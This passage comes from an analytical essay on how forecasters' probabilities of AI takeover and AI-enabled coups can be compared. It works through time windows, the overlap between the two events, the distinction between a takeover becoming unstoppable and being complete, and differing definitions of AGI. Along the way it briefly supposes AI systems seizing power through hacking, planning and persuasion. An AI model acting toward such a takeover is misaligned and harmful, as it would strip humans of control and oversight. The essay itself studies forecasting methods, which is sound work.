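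The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of a constant rate is almost certainly wrong, because Davidson expects the danger to arrive with very capable AI and be settled within about four years. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, he wouldn't rule out AI research being automated within three years. A few people might control superintelligent AI a year later, and one of them might use it to take power a year after that. If that sequence started in 2025, it would end around 2030, well inside Shlegeris's window.

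If all of Davidson's 10% fell within the next ten years, the combined figure would be between 35% and 45%. If very capable AI didn't arrive until the 2040s, the coup risk for the next decade might be under 1%, about a third of the 2% he would give for 30 years without AI. The combined figure would then stay below 36%. Assuming a constant rate gives an answer between these two, but Davidson doesn't expect the rate to be constant.

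The two events are probably not independent. Both need very capable AI, so they are more likely to occur together than independent events would be, which lowers the total. But if "takeover" means ending up with effectively all power, AI systems and a human ruler can't both have it, and the total is 38.5%. Finnveden's argument that successful coups would mostly happen where the AI was already loyal also favours a figure near the top of the range. The assumption about overlap matters little here, since it can't change the result by more than 3.5 points.

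A more serious problem is that Davidson was thinking about the United States. The 37% is therefore the chance that AI systems take over the world or that someone uses AI to seize one country, which is an odd combination to forecast. Two ways of fixing this give very different answers.

To estimate the chance that someone or something takes over the whole world, a forecaster would count only coups that lead to world domination. If 30% of US coups did, the invented share used earlier, the 10% estimate for thirty years would fall to 3%, or about 1% over ten years. The combined figure would be 35–36%, plus some probability for coups that begin in other countries and spread.

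Someone concerned about a coup in any country would need a higher number than Davidson's. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in at least one country were 40% over thirty years. At a constant rate, this would be about 16% over ten years, and the combined figure would be between 35% and 51%.

The thirty-year window is also uncertain, because Davidson gave the same 10% without a deadline in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). If the 10% is his estimate for all time, dividing it by decades makes no sense.

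### The date of a takeover

A takeover may become unstoppable years before it is complete. Forecasters who don't say which of these two points they are predicting can mean quite different things by "in the next ten years".

Achiam's estimate shows how wide this gap can be. He dismissed the idea that all humans would be physically dead by 2032. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* contrasts this with the idea that by 2032 the world might be on a path that inevitably leads to that outcome or another that destroys everything of value. A person could give the first a probability of one in a million and the second 10%. Critch's estimates for 2040 come to 28% if the outcome must have happened by then, and 68% if it need only have become inevitable.

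The same ambiguity affects the 35%. Suppose that a takeover takes three years to complete once nobody can stop it, and that the yearly chance of reaching the point of no return is constant. If Shlegeris meant that there is a 35% chance of reaching that point by 2036, then a complete takeover by 2036 requires reaching it by 2033:

1 − 0.65^(7/10) ≈ 26%

If he meant that there is a 35% chance of a complete takeover by 2036, then 35% is the chance of reaching the point of no return by 2033, and the chance of reaching it by 2036 is higher:

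1 − 0.65^(10/7) ≈ 46%

The three-year delay is invented, and the constant rate is as questionable here as it was for coups. If the delay were only a few weeks, the two readings would give nearly identical estimates. But if someone expects AI systems to gain power slowly, their estimate could change by 20 percentage points depending on a detail that forecasters seldom mention.

The start of the window can differ as well. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. His estimate can't go in a table of calendar forecasts until he says when he expects powerful AI to arrive.

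### Estimates that assume AGI

A forecaster who says "takeover is 50% likely if we get AGI" may be no more worried than Shlegeris, whose estimate is 35%. Shlegeris might think that sufficiently capable AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2036 (an invented figure) and that takeover is impossible without it. If so, his 35% implies a 50% chance of takeover given such AI.

Bouchard could accept that 50% and still put takeover by the end of 2032 below 0.05%, because half of less than 0.1% is less than 0.05%. Shlegeris's estimate would be at least 700 times higher, even though the two would agree completely about how dangerous AGI would be. Shlegeris's window runs about four years longer, which would explain a little of the gap, and the rest would come from a disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

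A very low estimate therefore doesn't show that its author thinks AI is safe. One person who read Achiam's statement wanted to ask him which of several beliefs explained it. He might expect no AGI by 2032, or expect AGI but think that only much smarter systems could take over. He might think misalignment wouldn't be bad enough to lead to a takeover, or he might find takeover plausible but expect some people to survive it. In that last case, he could give a high probability of takeover without contradicting his one-in-a-million estimate for extinction, so readers can infer almost nothing from that estimate about how likely he thinks a takeover is.

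Estimates that assume AGI must also use the same definition of AGI. In Bouchard's view, a general intelligence has to learn quickly and efficiently, and a system that slowly learned many skills doesn't qualify. The summit attendees gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined AGI as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and their median respondent expected it in 2032.

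These definitions matter for takeover because an AI system wouldn't need every human ability to seize power. It might need to be very good at hacking, planning and persuasion, but it could lack physical skills such as plumbing. Some researchers think that systems with the relevant abilities could arrive before any that meet some definitions of AGI. If so, Bouchard's limit of 0.1% doesn't apply to all takeovers, because an AI that learns slowly might still take over if it has already acquired enough dangerous skills.

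### Where arithmetic stops

Shlegeris's ten-year estimate, a 35% chance of takeover by 2036, implies at least a 35% chance of takeover by 2100. If he also regards a takeover as permanent, he must give at least 35% to the summit organisers' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, which is higher than the 25% their median respondent gave.

How much higher than 35% his estimate for 2100 should be is a matter of judgement. At a constant rate, 35% over ten years becomes 73% over thirty:

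1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73%

But if he thinks that within the coming decade people will either lose control of AI or learn to keep it under control, his thirty-year figure might be only 40%. No formula can determine which figure he would give, or how most changes to the definition would affect his estimate. If the definition included AI systems that gain power through honest trade, or a gradual loss of human influence, his number would rise by an amount that depends on beliefs he hasn't published.

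Somebody else's ratio of extinction to takeover can't fill such gaps, because it isn't evidence of what the forecaster believes. Hubinger, for instance, puts extinction at more than 10% but hasn't said how likely he thinks takeover is. Dividing 10% by Greenblatt's 25% gives a takeover probability of at least 40%, which is higher than Shlegeris's estimate, while dividing by something close to 100%, as Yudkowsky and Soares would, gives a little over 10%, which is much lower than Shlegeris's. Hubinger's extinction estimate may also include ways for AI to kill everyone without taking over.

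Greenblatt's ratio can be applied to Shlegeris's estimate only because Shlegeris adopted it. The commenter who compares takeovers to airliner accidents gives takeover nearly the same probability as Shlegeris does, about 37% if takeover includes every future in which superintelligence kills more than 1% of people. But that commenter expects about 89% of people to die in a takeover, so the expected death toll is 33% of humanity, nearly twice the 17.5% that follows from Shlegeris's estimate.

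Using one forecaster's ratio to convert another's estimate can also produce baseless results. Davidson's probabilities for a US coup and for AI takeover are both about 10%. Applying that one-to-one ratio to Shlegeris's 35% estimate for AI takeover would imply that he also puts a coup at 35%, and the chance of at least one of the two at up to 70%. Nothing he has written supports this. Davidson's numbers are equal because of what he believes about company executives, the US government and the difficulty of alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is much harder would raise the takeover figure without necessarily changing the coup figure. A plotter who can't build a loyal AI might even be less likely to stay in power.

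The calculation above, which adds Davidson's 3.5% to Shlegeris's 35%, has a milder version of the same flaw. Davidson's coup estimate depends on when he expects superhuman AI and how well he expects people to control it. Shlegeris may disagree with him about both, so the 37% isn't either man's forecast. Getting Shlegeris's own forecast would require asking him how likely he thinks it is that a person or small group will use AI to take over the world by 2036, and whether his 35% already includes any of those cases.
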